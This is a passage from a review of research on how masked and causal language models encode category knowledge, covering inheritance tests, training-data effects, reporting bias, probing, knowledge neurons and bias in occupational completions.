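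The full collection has 49,280 pairs, based on properties that people listed for everyday things and researchers later extended by hand. The inheritance tests use the 13,888 pairs about animals. The table shows the average accuracy of 22 models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Example of a correct statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar animal | A robin can fly. | 67.1% |
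| New animal | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distraction first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2% |
| Distraction in between | The same, but with the dax introduced after the wug | 47.2% |

Models do no worse when the wug is added, which rules out memory for the exact phrase "a robin can fly". They could still be relying on association, because "robin" is the only animal word that could make "can fly" more likely. In the last two tests, the robin and the penguin appear in both versions of the text, and the only difference is whether the final sentence is about the wug or the dax, so association between "robin" and "can fly" no longer helps. The model has to keep track of which new animal is a robin and which is a penguin, and the average model failed when the penguin came last.

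When distractions were added, large causal models tended to assign the property to the most recently mentioned animal, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored as much as 26 points below chance. Distractions also made masked models less accurate, but the position of the distraction had no systematic effect.

Misra and colleagues worry that some successes are accidental, since the models were right about the wug in 41.3% of the cases where they had been wrong about the robin. But that is below the 50% expected from guessing. Combined with the averages in the table, the 41.3% figure implies that the models were right about the wug in roughly 82% of the cases where they had been right about the robin. So in the simple test, a model's prediction for the new animal mostly follows its prediction for the familiar one. Misra and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how many mistakes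 the distracting sentences would cause in human readers.

In the later paper *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024) found that worked examples and instructions can produce real inheritance in causal models. However, some models went back to relying on superficial cues when the task was slightly reformulated.

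In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four instruction-tuned models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of the questions paired a category with one of its members, and the rest included non-members that could be mistaken for members, such as bees for "bird". The models answered correctly 79% to 90% of the time. When the property in the question did not match the one in the premise, they correctly preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they weren't just approving every related pair.

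The models were still more likely to answer yes the more a thing resembled the category, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 on a similarity measure based on human judgments. This is not necessarily a defect, because people are also more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds.

All of these models had read about real animals, so it is hard to know what they inferred. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by mixing facts about eight invented things into the continued training of causal models. The things formed a hierarchy, but the text never named the categories and only described which properties the things shared. When a model learned a new property of one thing, it extended that property more strongly to the thing's closest relative than to things in other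 categories. This difference disappeared when the training text left out the shared properties.

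## What the training text explains

Much of BERT's training text comes from English Wikipedia, which anyone can search. A researcher can check whether a correct completion repeats a phrase from that text, or whether the words involved are common there. Showing that the phrase or the frequency of the words caused the completion is much harder.

### Phrases and word counts

Ravichander and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences of the form "X is a Y" that matched their noun-category pairs. When Wikipedia contained a pair in this form, BERT got it right 78.3% of the time. The average over all 576 nouns was 67.5%, assuming they used the test with nine categories. The nouns BERT got right were also more frequent, averaging about 5,098 occurrences, compared with 4,360 for the others. This 17% difference is statistically significant but small.

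These results are consistent with memorization but don't prove it, because a pair that appears as "X is a Y" probably appears in many other sentences too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the pairs are common and half are rare, and that BERT gets 90% of the common ones and 50% of the rare ones right, whether or not the exact phrase appears in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia has the phrase for 80% of the common pairs and 20% of the rare ones, BERT will score 82% on pairs with the phrase and 58% on pairs without it, a 24-point gap due entirely to how common the pairs are.

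BERT's 78.3% could also include correct answers for nouns whose phrase wasn't in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia had the phrase for half of the nouns, BERT must have got at least about 57% of the other half right, far more than it would have by always naming the most common category. But the comparison with word2vec showed that association could account for much of that.

### Estimating causes without retraining

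The direct experiment would be to delete the phrase from the training text, train BERT again and compare the two models. This is too expensive to do for thousands of facts. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, instead estimated the effect from models that already existed. They considered three possible causes:

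| Possible cause | What the model would do | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | Repeat a sentence from the training text | Two wordings of one fact, only one of which is in the text |
| Wording and answer | Give the usual answer for that wording, whatever the subject | The wording's most common answer and its next most common |
| Subject and answer | Give the word that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the question | The subject's most frequent companion and the next most frequent |

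They drew a graph of everything they thought could influence a completion, and used it to work out which factors to hold constant. The adjustment is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

where do(X) means setting X by intervention, Y is the model's answer, and the sum runs over the values z of the other factors. In the invented example above, z is whether a pair is common. Comparing common pairs with common pairs and rare pairs with rare pairs gives a difference of zero, which is the true effect.

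Testing the third cause also required prompts with a different meaning. "Apple" is the correct answer to "Safari is a product of ____", but it also shares more sentences with the browser's name than "Google" does (269 versus 256). The added prompts, such as "Safari was sold to ____", should have a different answer, but a model relying on which words appear together would still predict "Apple".

The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. An effect of 10 means the cause makes the model 10 points more likely to give the answer in question.

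| Model | Exact sentence | Wording and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained BERTs, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

A program that always answered correctly would score between 0 and 1.6 on these measures, and networks with random parameters scored close to zero in most cases. So if the graph is right, the effects of training are real. For BERT, association with the subject matters much more than memory of an exact sentence. But Elazar and colleagues counted a sentence as different if it had even one extra comma, so they may have missed some memorization.

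The adjustment works only if the graph includes every factor that affects both the text and the answer, and no one can test that from the data. Some of the association effect may also come from reasonable guessing. Nobody bought Safari, so "Safari was sold to ____" has no right answer, and a name that often appears with "Safari" is as good a guess as any.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of fact. For the 25 retrained BERTs, association with the subject had an effect of 57.6 points on questions about capitals and almost none on questions about occupations. Exact sentences had an effect of 42 points on questions about religion. These are encyclopedia facts, so the figures for the is-a relation could be quite different.

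It's unclear why RoBERTa relied more on the wording and less on the subject. Elazar and colleagues suggest it may be because RoBERTa, unlike BERT, had no second training task about pairs of sentences. But they trained only one RoBERTa, and it also differs from BERT in its vocabulary and training recipe.

### Which words the answer depends on

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, left the training text alone and changed the sentences given to the model. They used about 4.8 million cases from Wikipedia, including a sentence that gives the date of Columbus's death. They masked the date and recorded how well the model restored it, then masked some of the remaining words too and measured the loss. They chose those words in four ways:

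- The words that settle the answer, here "Columbus" and "died".
- The words closest to the blank, "died" and "was".
- The words that most often occur with the answer, "Columbus" and "explorer".
- Random words, as a control.

| Other words masked | BERT-large accuracy | RoBERTa-large accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 42.8% |
| Random words | 27.1% | 32.7% |
| Words that settle the answer | 22.1% | 28.3% |
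| Words that often occur with the answer | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| Closest words | 2.7% | 9.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models capture facts ineffectively, because they depend most on nearby words and least on the words that determine the answer. The result for nearby words is weaker evidence than it looks, because without "died" and "was" a model can hardly tell that a date belongs in the gap. Much of the drop in performance is therefore probably due to missing grammatical cues. The effects of the two middle groups are also hard to separate, since the groups share about 44% of their words. The comparison with random words is more informative. Hiding the subject and the relation lowered performance by only 4 to 5 points more than hiding words at random, so the models must often have found the answer from something else in the sentence.

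Reliance on nearby words helps explain why a model can restore a word in a Wikipedia sentence but fail a short prompt about the same fact. SpanBERT, a masked model trained to restore whole stretches of text, relied on neighboring words to restore "England" in a sentence about the hamlet of Drayton, but could not produce "England" for short prompts about where Drayton is. Across all the facts, models did better on short prompts when they had relied on the subject and the relation in the original sentence, and worse when they had relied on the closest words. This pattern across facts is only a correlation, and the study's method shows what a completion depends on now, not which training sentences the model learned it from.

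### What people leave unsaid

Word counts can also skew what a model learns, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because people usually don't mention a banana's color when it is yellow. Researchers call this distortion reporting bias.

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2021) compared the colors that books mention for 521 everyday objects with people's ratings of how often each object appears in each of 11 colors. In the books, only 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, included a color word, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any color, such as cars. The color the books named most often was correct for only 43.9% of the single-color objects.

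RoBERTa was right about 42.9% of these objects, even though Paik and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the best result for each object. The models' color rankings for these objects had an average correlation of 0.63 with the counts from books and 0.40 with people's ratings. Paik and colleagues take this as evidence that training on text alone limits what a model can learn. But the correlation with people's ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.43, for objects that can be any color, so reporting bias can explain only a small part of the models' errors about color.

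In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested whether larger models have the same problem. RoBERTa-large ranked "green" first even with the prompt "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color ____". But after five worked examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, two causal models, gave the right color for 82.3% and 80.8% of the single-color objects. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

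Text therefore contains enough information to work out that bananas are yellow, and RoBERTa's failure does not extend to all models trained on text. Liu and colleagues caution that the larger models may simply have memorized longer passages. The book counts cover only phrases of two or three words, so they miss sentences such as "Most bananas turn yellow as they ripen".

Neither study tested categories, but the same bias should affect sentences about them. People have less reason to write "A robin is a bird" than "A whale is a mammal", because the first is as obvious as a banana being yellow. If models only counted such sentences, they might do best on surprising members of a category. The typicality results show that they do better on typical members, so they must be learning about those members from other kinds of sentences.

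### What RoBERTa learned, and when

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa-base from scratch, saved about 62 copies during training, and gave each copy the same tests.

| Kind of test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Preferring "These casseroles disgust Kayla" to "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | Learned early and steadily |
| Facts and everyday knowledge | "You can use ____ to bathe your dog" | Learned slowly, with some tests fluctuating |
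| Reasoning | "A chicken ____ has horns", with choices from "never" to "always" | Mostly unstable or not learned |

On one set of grammar tests, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and everyday knowledge, the network took more than half of the training to reach 97% of its best score. On the chicken question and others like it, the network did best before it had learned anything. Its scores on comparing the sizes of objects stayed close to chance.

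The test closest to category knowledge, one of the reasoning tests, used prompts such as "A ferry and a floatplane are both a type of ____". The model had to choose a category that covered both from a short list. This test showed clearer signs of learning than the other reasoning tests. The task is harder than naming a category for one thing, but the short list makes it easier than filling an open blank.

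Liu and colleagues also varied the training text. Models trained on about 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia, news or stories alone still learned grammar first, but their learning of facts depended heavily on the source and was very slow with stories. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference. Adding news and stories, for a total of 36 gigabytes, improved every kind of knowledge. Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity, although the mixed collection was also the largest.

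Elazar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa and saved a copy after each of 83 passes through the text. The effect of exact sentences, a sign of memorization, stayed around zero for about 30 passes, then rose slowly to 5.4 points. The influence of companion words and usual answers had settled after 20 passes, and accuracy on facts stayed around 22% for most of the training. The copies that Liu and colleagues tested had gone through their text fewer than three times and were still learning facts, so word-for-word memory is unlikely to explain most of that learning. It could still matter for a phrase that many different documents repeat.

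### An invented taxonomy

Sobotka and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can go beyond the phrases it has seen, by using eight things whose names and properties they had made up. They used versions of Pythia and OLMo 2 with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

The eight things form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four, and all eight belong to one large group. Each of these groups, including the pairs, has its own two properties, which all its members share. The two things in a pair therefore have six properties in common, things in the same group of four have at least four, and any two things have at least two. The text states these properties in sentences like "bisder gruffles deakly", using 30 different wordings, and never names the groups.

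The test then works as follows:

1. Teach the model a new property of one thing, such as "bisder chubbles bragely".
2. Never mention this property with its partner in the pair, "ruper".
3. Give each of the six other things a new property of its own, as a control.
4. Measure which of these properties the model finds most probable for "ruper".

The score, which Sobotka and colleagues call the induction advantage, is

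A = mean over wordings of [log p(P | target) − mean of log p(C | target)]

where the target is "ruper", P is its partner's property and C runs over the six controls. The controls are necessary because training makes all the invented properties more probable, whatever the subject. A score above zero means that the model extends a property to the thing's partner more readily than to things outside the pair.

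The models' scores were above zero, and 10 of the 12 test wordings had never appeared in the training sentences. Memorized phrases cannot explain the result, because no sentence linked "ruper" to the property. A simple count of which words occur together cannot explain it either. The advantage depended on the shared properties, so the models must have used them to group things.

This is generalization, but it doesn't require a rule about categories. "Bisder" and "ruper" appear with the same six properties, so training probably gives them similar internal vectors, and what the model learns about one then also affects the other. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, grouping the vectors by similarity recovered the whole hierarchy. Indirect association between words, through the properties they share, could produce all of this. Whether that counts as category knowledge depends on how much more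 than similarity one thinks a category needs.

Models that had more training on ordinary text beforehand generalized better. Larger models generalized less from the same amount of invented text and memorized individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it is easier for a small model to store what the group has in common, while a large one can store each fact separately. This is plausible, but each model kept the learning rate of its original training, so size was not the only difference. Larger models might also catch up with more data.

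The new knowledge was easily lost or overridden. When training no longer included the invented sentences, both the facts and the generalization faded within a few hundred steps. Training on a second taxonomy that regrouped the same things erased the first, and the models learned the second less well than models that had never been trained on the first. A few examples in the prompt were also enough to make a model follow a different grouping from the one it had learned.

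Real categories are larger and messier than this one, and few facts about them recur in every batch of training text the way the invented ones did. Sobotka and colleagues also didn't test masked models or category names, but they point out that a label such as "is an animal" is formally just another shared property. If masked models generalize in the same way, BERT could complete "A bittern is a ____" with "bird" because its training text describes bitterns much as it describes herons, even if that text never calls a bittern a bird.

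### Building the relations in

If ordinary text teaches the is-a relation only indirectly, one remedy is to train a model on the relation itself. In *BALAUR*, Mircea and Cheung (2023) trained a large BERT using WordNet's relations and compared it with an identical model trained without them. BALAUR adds a small network for each of four relations: hypernyms, hyponyms, synonyms and opposites. During training, each network takes BERT's internal vector for a word and learns to map it close to the vectors of related concepts. The hypernym network, for example, should map "dog" close to "canine" and "animal" and far from unrelated concepts. The error on this task is included in the training loss, so BERT's own vectors have to encode the relations too.

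Mircea and Cheung then tested both models on 5,217 prompts of the form "In the context of hypernymy, a dog is a type of ____".

| Measure, over the whole vocabulary | Without BALAUR | With BALAUR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word first | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Top-five score | 14.7% | 15.4% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| Subject repeated as the answer | 87.8% | 69.6% |

The clearest change was that BALAUR repeated the subject less often than the ordinary model when naming its category. For "a church is a type of ____", the ordinary model gave "church" a probability of 75% and "building" about 1%, while BALAUR gave them 27% and 21%. For a volcano, the second choice changed from "lava" to "mountain". But in the reverse task, naming a member of a category, repetition rose slightly, from 64.2% to 69.4%.

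The scores are very low partly because only direct hypernyms count as correct, so many true answers from higher up in WordNet are marked wrong. Even so, the gains are small given that BALAUR was probably trained on many of the pairs it was tested on, since the training relations and the answer key both come from WordNet.

BALAUR improved more on a task without blanks. The models were trained further on ordinary examples of inference, then had to judge, for instance, whether talking to someone in a taxi means talking to someone in a car. BALAUR raised accuracy on such sentences from 65.5% to 76.9%. A model can therefore gain information about categories while its top completions barely change.

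## Evidence from inside the network

Completions can understate what a network encodes, as they did for BALAUR, or overstate it, because a model can produce "bird" just by repeating a stored phrase. Some researchers therefore try to read category information directly from a network's internal vectors. Others change those vectors and measure the effect on the answer.

### Training a classifier on the vectors

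Ravichander and colleagues trained a probing classifier to recognize the is-a relation, using nouns from their 576-item set:

1. Take two words, such as "skyscraper" and "building", and find a Wikipedia sentence for each.
2. Run BERT on both sentences and keep its vectors for the two words, w₁ and w₂. BERT's own parameters stay fixed.
3. Join w₁, w₂, their difference and their entry-by-entry product into one long vector.
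4. Train a small network with one hidden layer to decide whether the second word is a category of the first.

Half of the pairs were true. The false ones used a wrong category from the same broad group (animals, plants or objects), so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting that two words were vaguely related.

The main worry, which Shin and colleagues raised as an argument for prompts, is that such a classifier may learn the task by itself. According to *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020), Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 how serious this problem is. They trained classifiers to predict words' parts of speech, then trained the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned labels. Classifiers with hidden layers were about as accurate on the random labels as on the real ones. No language model could have known the random labels beforehand,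 so the classifiers must have memorized them.

Ravichander and colleagues guarded against memorization by testing the classifier only on member words it had not seen in training. They then compared its results on category words it had seen with its results on category words it had not.

| Input to the classifier | Category words seen in training | New category words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's vectors for both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
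| Older word vectors (best of three kinds) | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT's vector for the category word only | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The 92.8% is evidence that BERT's vectors contain real information about categories. To recognize an unfamiliar bird, the classifier must have learned what BERT's vectors for birds have in common, and the older vectors were much less useful for this. But what it learned about birds and tools hardly helped with a new category such as vegetables, where BERT's vectors were no better than the older ones. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT has no systematic is-a relation that such a classifier can find.

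That conclusion may be too strong. The set has only nine categories, and each round of training probably left out about three of them. The remaining six or so are very few for learning what "is a kind of" means in general, so the failure could come from the training data rather than from BERT.

### Distances and directions

Limisiewicz and Mareček looked for the shape of WordNet's hierarchy in BERT-large. Their probe rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension, so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in WordNet:

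d(i, j) = ‖s ⊙ V(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the two words' vectors, V is the rotation, s is the list of scaling factors, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Squaring the distance makes it easier to fit a tree into ordinary space. If "bird" is at (0, 0), "robin" at (1, 0) and "hawk" at (0, 1), then the robin and the hawk are each at a squared distance of 1 from "bird" and 2 from each other, just as in the tree.

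A similar probe matches the squared length of a word's vector to the word's depth, the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy. In both probes, a dimension with a scaling factor near zero has almost no effect, so the researchers could count the dimensions that mattered.

For depth, 19 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions were enough for a rank correlation of 0.88 with WordNet. Distance required 263 dimensions for a correlation of 0.81, and restricting the probe to 52 lowered it to 0.74. Depth is simpler because it measures how specific a word is but not what it is a kind of, so a bird and a tool can have the same depth.

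As a control, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the probe on randomly generated trees. The correlations were only 0.14 for depth and 0.22 for distance, even on the training data, so the probe could not learn just any structure. But the control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe memorized individual words. Common words appear in both the training and test sentences, so the probe could have learned where "dog" belongs without learning anything that applies to other words. If each sentence had its own random tree, the control would not detect this, because a word would have no fixed place to memorize.

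Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, kept every test word out of training and left out pairs that occurred in the same sentence. They used nouns with hand-labeled senses and the same six relations as in their earlier comparison with people. For each relation r, their probe gives a pair of words the score

z(r) = wᵀ W(r) v

where w and v are the words' vectors and W(r) is a table of weights that the probe learns. It chooses the relation with the highest score, or "unrelated". Swapping the words can change the score, so the probe can represent a relation that runs in only one direction.

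They also trained the probe on random vectors and subtracted those results, to remove whatever a probe can achieve just by learning how common each relation is. The table shows the remaining performance at recognizing that the second word names a category the first belongs to.

| Test | fastText (fixed word vectors) | ModernBERT (masked) | LLaMA 3.1 8B (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for direct categories | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
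| Share of pairs right in both orders | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| F1 for categories two to nine steps up | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

ModernBERT's F1 for direct categories was 0.42 before the subtraction, so almost half of that score came from the probe and the mix of relations. ModernBERT scores nearly as high as LLaMA here with about a twentieth of the parameters, but both scores are low. Before the subtraction, the probe got 17% of ModernBERT's pairs right in both orders, meaning it also identified the reverse relation when the words were swapped.

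The last row is a stricter test of transitivity than Lin and Ng's, because the probe was trained only on direct pairs. Scores fell as the number of steps grew. All these results apply to probes of one mathematical form. A more flexible probe might find more, but it would also be better at learning the task by itself.

Together with the earlier probes, these results suggest that the vectors encode a general is-a relation much less well than they encode where particular words and categories belong.

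Cao and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on the word and how much on its sentence. Hiding the word from ModernBERT behind a mask marker lowered the F1 for direct categories by 0.11 on average, and disrupting the network's use of context lowered it by 0.15. For LLaMA the word mattered more, with drops of 0.17 and 0.06 respectively. Much of the information about birds in ModernBERT's vector for "robin" may therefore come from the sentence around it.

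### Neurons that change the answer

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To find out what affects a completion, researchers have to intervene.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did this with the smaller BERT. Each of its 12 layers has a block of 3,072 neurons, and each neuron's activation sets how much of a stored vector the block adds to its output. Dai and colleagues suspected that some of these neurons hold facts. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ and adding up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

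score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

They kept the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact. Then they changed those neurons and looked at the completion:

- Setting the neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average.
- Doubling their activation raised it by 31%.
- Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their strong activation changed it by less than 2%.

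The first result is less impressive than it looks. Since only one neuron changes at a time, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability drops when that neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore selected neurons for the same effect they then reported, that switching them off lowers the answer's probability. Doubling the activation is a better test, because the selection never involved values above normal.

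A 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28, which may well leave the same word ranked first. Most of what supports the answer must be elsewhere in the network.

Other evidence suggests that the neurons respond to more than the answer word. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital were most active for sentences that called the missing city the capital. They were much less active for a sentence that called it an iconic destination, although the missing word was still "Dublin". But two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.2 of their roughly four neurons, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Some "knowledge neurons" may therefore represent a relation, such as being a capital, more than any single fact.

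*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) challenges the claim that such neurons are evidence of knowledge. An edit that makes "Dublin" more likely would work just as well if the neuron supported only a habit of wording. Single neurons are also easy to misread. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, describes research on BERT in which the apparent meanings of individual neurons were illusory. The causes were quirks of the dataset, the way similar meanings cluster in BERT's vector space, and mistakes by the people who labeled the examples.

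Dai and colleagues edited facts such as capitals and birthplaces. Categories would be a harder case, because a neuron that raises the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" might do so for anything small with wings.

In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited categories directly in GPT-2 small, a causal model. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's vector as a long list of features, and trained them so that each animal and each group of animals had its own feature. Suppressing one concept's feature cut accuracy on questions about it to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on other concepts stayed between 91% and 100%. However, the researchers had first trained GPT-2 on the taxonomy and had built the hierarchy into the autoencoders' training. The result shows that researchers can give a model editable categories, but not that GPT-2 had organized animals this way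 by itself.

### Taxonomy or similarity

If dogs are daxable, a model could decide that corgis are too because a corgi is a kind of dog, or because corgis resemble dogs. The answers of the four causal models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested depended on both. To see whether the models keep the two apart internally, Rodriguez and colleagues swapped parts of their vectors:

1. Ask whether orchids are daxable, given that birds are. The answer should be no.
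2. Ask the same about robins. The answer should be yes.
3. Copy part of the internal vector from the robin question into the orchid question, and leave everything else alone.
4. If that part carries the judgment "this is a kind of that", the model should now answer yes about orchids.

A training procedure found which part to copy. Copying worked best in the middle layers, around the last token of the second noun. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The success rates dropped, so the procedure was not just learning to force any answer they chose.

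They then tested the same swaps on cases where taxonomy and similarity conflict, such as an atypical bird, or a bee, which resembles a bird but is not one. The table shows the range across the four models.

| How they measured similarity | Mixed cases | Conflicting cases |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices of the odd one out | 80–85% | 63–67% |
| Vectors for word senses | 86–90% | 81–85% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The first row supports this well, but the second shows a drop of only three to five points, so the degree of entanglement depends on what counts as similar. A swap also counts as a success only if it produces the taxonomically correct answer, so some swaps may have failed simply because the models' own answers were less reliable on conflicting cases.

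These models are instruction-tuned and have 2 to 9 billion parameters, so BERT may not work the same way. The technique could still be used on BERT, because it only requires copying vectors and measuring an output. In a masked model, that output could be the probabilities of "bird" and "flower" in a blank.

### When the vectors do better than the answers

Several studies compare the two kinds of evidence on the same task. *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties* (Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) tests whether masked models place a word closer to its direct category than to the category above that. The researchers gave each model the word with its dictionary definition and averaged the model's vectors over the text. With these vectors, BERT and RoBERTa put the direct category closer in 75% to 79% of cases. When the researchers instead scored sentences with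 a version of the pseudo-log-likelihood, the same models were right only 50% to 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge that sentence scores miss, because fastText's fixed word vectors scored 80% on the same test. Definitions often name the direct category or share words with its definition, so the vectors could be close without the network encoding anything about the hierarchy. The sentence test was also awkward because it strung together two statements and three definitions, and most of the score would have come from the definitions.

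In BERT and RoBERTa, a word's vector was closer to its category than to a co-hyponym in only 37% to 42% of cases, so a word like "robin" is usually nearer to "hawk" than to "bird". Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues count this as a failure because WordNet has one step from robin to bird and two from robin to hawk. I think this is a reasonable way to arrange words by meaning, but it makes plain distance between vectors a poor test of the is-a relation.

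McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, though for causal rather than masked models, and for analogies rather than categories. One task was finding phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that echo each other in form and meaning. A probe on the vectors of the smallest LLaMA 3 model had a mean average precision of 0.93. When they asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to rate the candidates, it scored 0.18. They describe the difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it can do.

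The size of this gap is misleading. Echoing phrases usually stand close together, and a program that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The vectors come from the whole sermon, so they may carry information about position, and the probe may have solved this much easier problem instead. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates in the prompted version to remove such clues. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 on the shuffled version, so the text contains enough information to do the task, but their success is not evidence about what the small LLaMA model encodes.

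On a second task, matching stories with the same moral, the probe and the prompt both scored about 0.35. Researchers therefore need to test for a gap between encoded and expressed knowledge on each task, and to control for shortcuts available only to the probe.

### From words to pictures

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested category knowledge without relying on the wording of a statement about robins. They connected a causal language model to an image network that had never been trained on text. They kept both networks fixed and trained only a small connector between them.

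They trained the connector on questions such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" for 1,216 kinds of thing. In the strictest version, the training questions mentioned none of 53 broader categories such as "bird". They then showed the system new pictures and asked about those categories. If it recognized a parrot as a bird, the link from parrots to birds had to come from the language model, since neither the image network nor the connector had been trained on the word "bird".

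The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the language model. The score averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no".

| Training pictures | Score on the broader categories |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.4 |
| Labels shuffled within a category (an eagle labeled "cardinal") | 79.8 |
| Labels shuffled across categories (a kayak labeled "crow") | 50.0 |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 39.2 |

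Xu and colleagues also replaced the trained parameters of smaller language models with random ones, and performance fell close to chance. This is good evidence that a language model can apply its category knowledge outside the sentences it learned from. A stored phrase like "a parrot is a bird" would help little unless the picture first activated something that the model treats as a parrot.

The third row is harder to interpret. If the model applied only the rule "if it's a crow, it's a bird", a kayak labeled "crow" should have counted as a bird, but it didn't. Xu and colleagues infer that the model represents members of a category as looking alike. Another possibility is that the connector never translated kayaks into crows. It only had to produce an input that led to the right answers to questions about crows, and such an input might not activate the rest of the model's information about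 them.

No one has run this test on masked models. A connector could feed pictures into BERT in the same way, and BERT would fill in a blank instead of answering yes or no. The experiment would be worth running because BERT's vocabulary and its sensitivity to articles would matter less if the subject of the sentence were a picture.

### Present, used and expressed

Claims that a network "knows" something about categories can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

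- **Present:** a probe can recover the information from the vectors, and controls show that the probe didn't supply it.
- **Used:** changing that information inside the network changes what the network predicts.
- **Expressed:** some prompt gets the network to produce the information in words.

A masked model probably uses category information far more often than it has to state it. Representing robins like other birds helps the model restore "nest" in a sentence about a robin. Training rewards this millions of times, but it rewards naming the category only when a text does so.

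One experiment on BERT could connect all three. A researcher would train a probe to separate birds from fish, move the vector for "robin" towards the fish, and read the completions of two sentences, "A robin is a ____" and "The robin built a ____". A shift of the same size in a random direction would be the control. If only the first completion changed, the probe would have found little more than a link to the word "bird". If "nest" also became less likely in the second sentence, BERT would be using the same information to predict what robins do.

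## Completions about people and animals

Unlike "A robin is a ____", the sentence "The man worked as a ____" has no single right answer, because a man can have almost any job. Researchers who study such open-ended sentences compare the completions for different subjects and treat the differences as signs of what the model associates with each subject.

### Jobs and names

Hugging Face's page for RoBERTa base gives two examples as a warning about bias:

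| The man worked as a ____ | Probability | The Black woman worked as a ____ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic | 8.7% | waitress | 22.2% |
| waiter | 8.2% | prostitute | 19.3% |
| butcher | 7.3% | maid | 6.5% |
| miner | 4.6% | secretary | 5.4% |
| guard | 4.0% | nurse | 5.2% |

The second list is more demeaning and narrower, with five words taking 59% of the probability compared with 33% in the first. But the prompts differ in both race and gender, so separating the two effects would require testing at least "The Black man" and "The woman" as well. Real employment figures can't explain the 19% for "prostitute", but reporting bias might, since people write about what they find noteworthy.

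Google PAIR's interactive article *What Have Language Models Learned?* (2021) has examples that fit the real world better. BERT predicts that people named Elsie are older than people named Lauren, which is true on average. It also predicts more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane, and women do hold a larger share of the jobs it links to feminine names.

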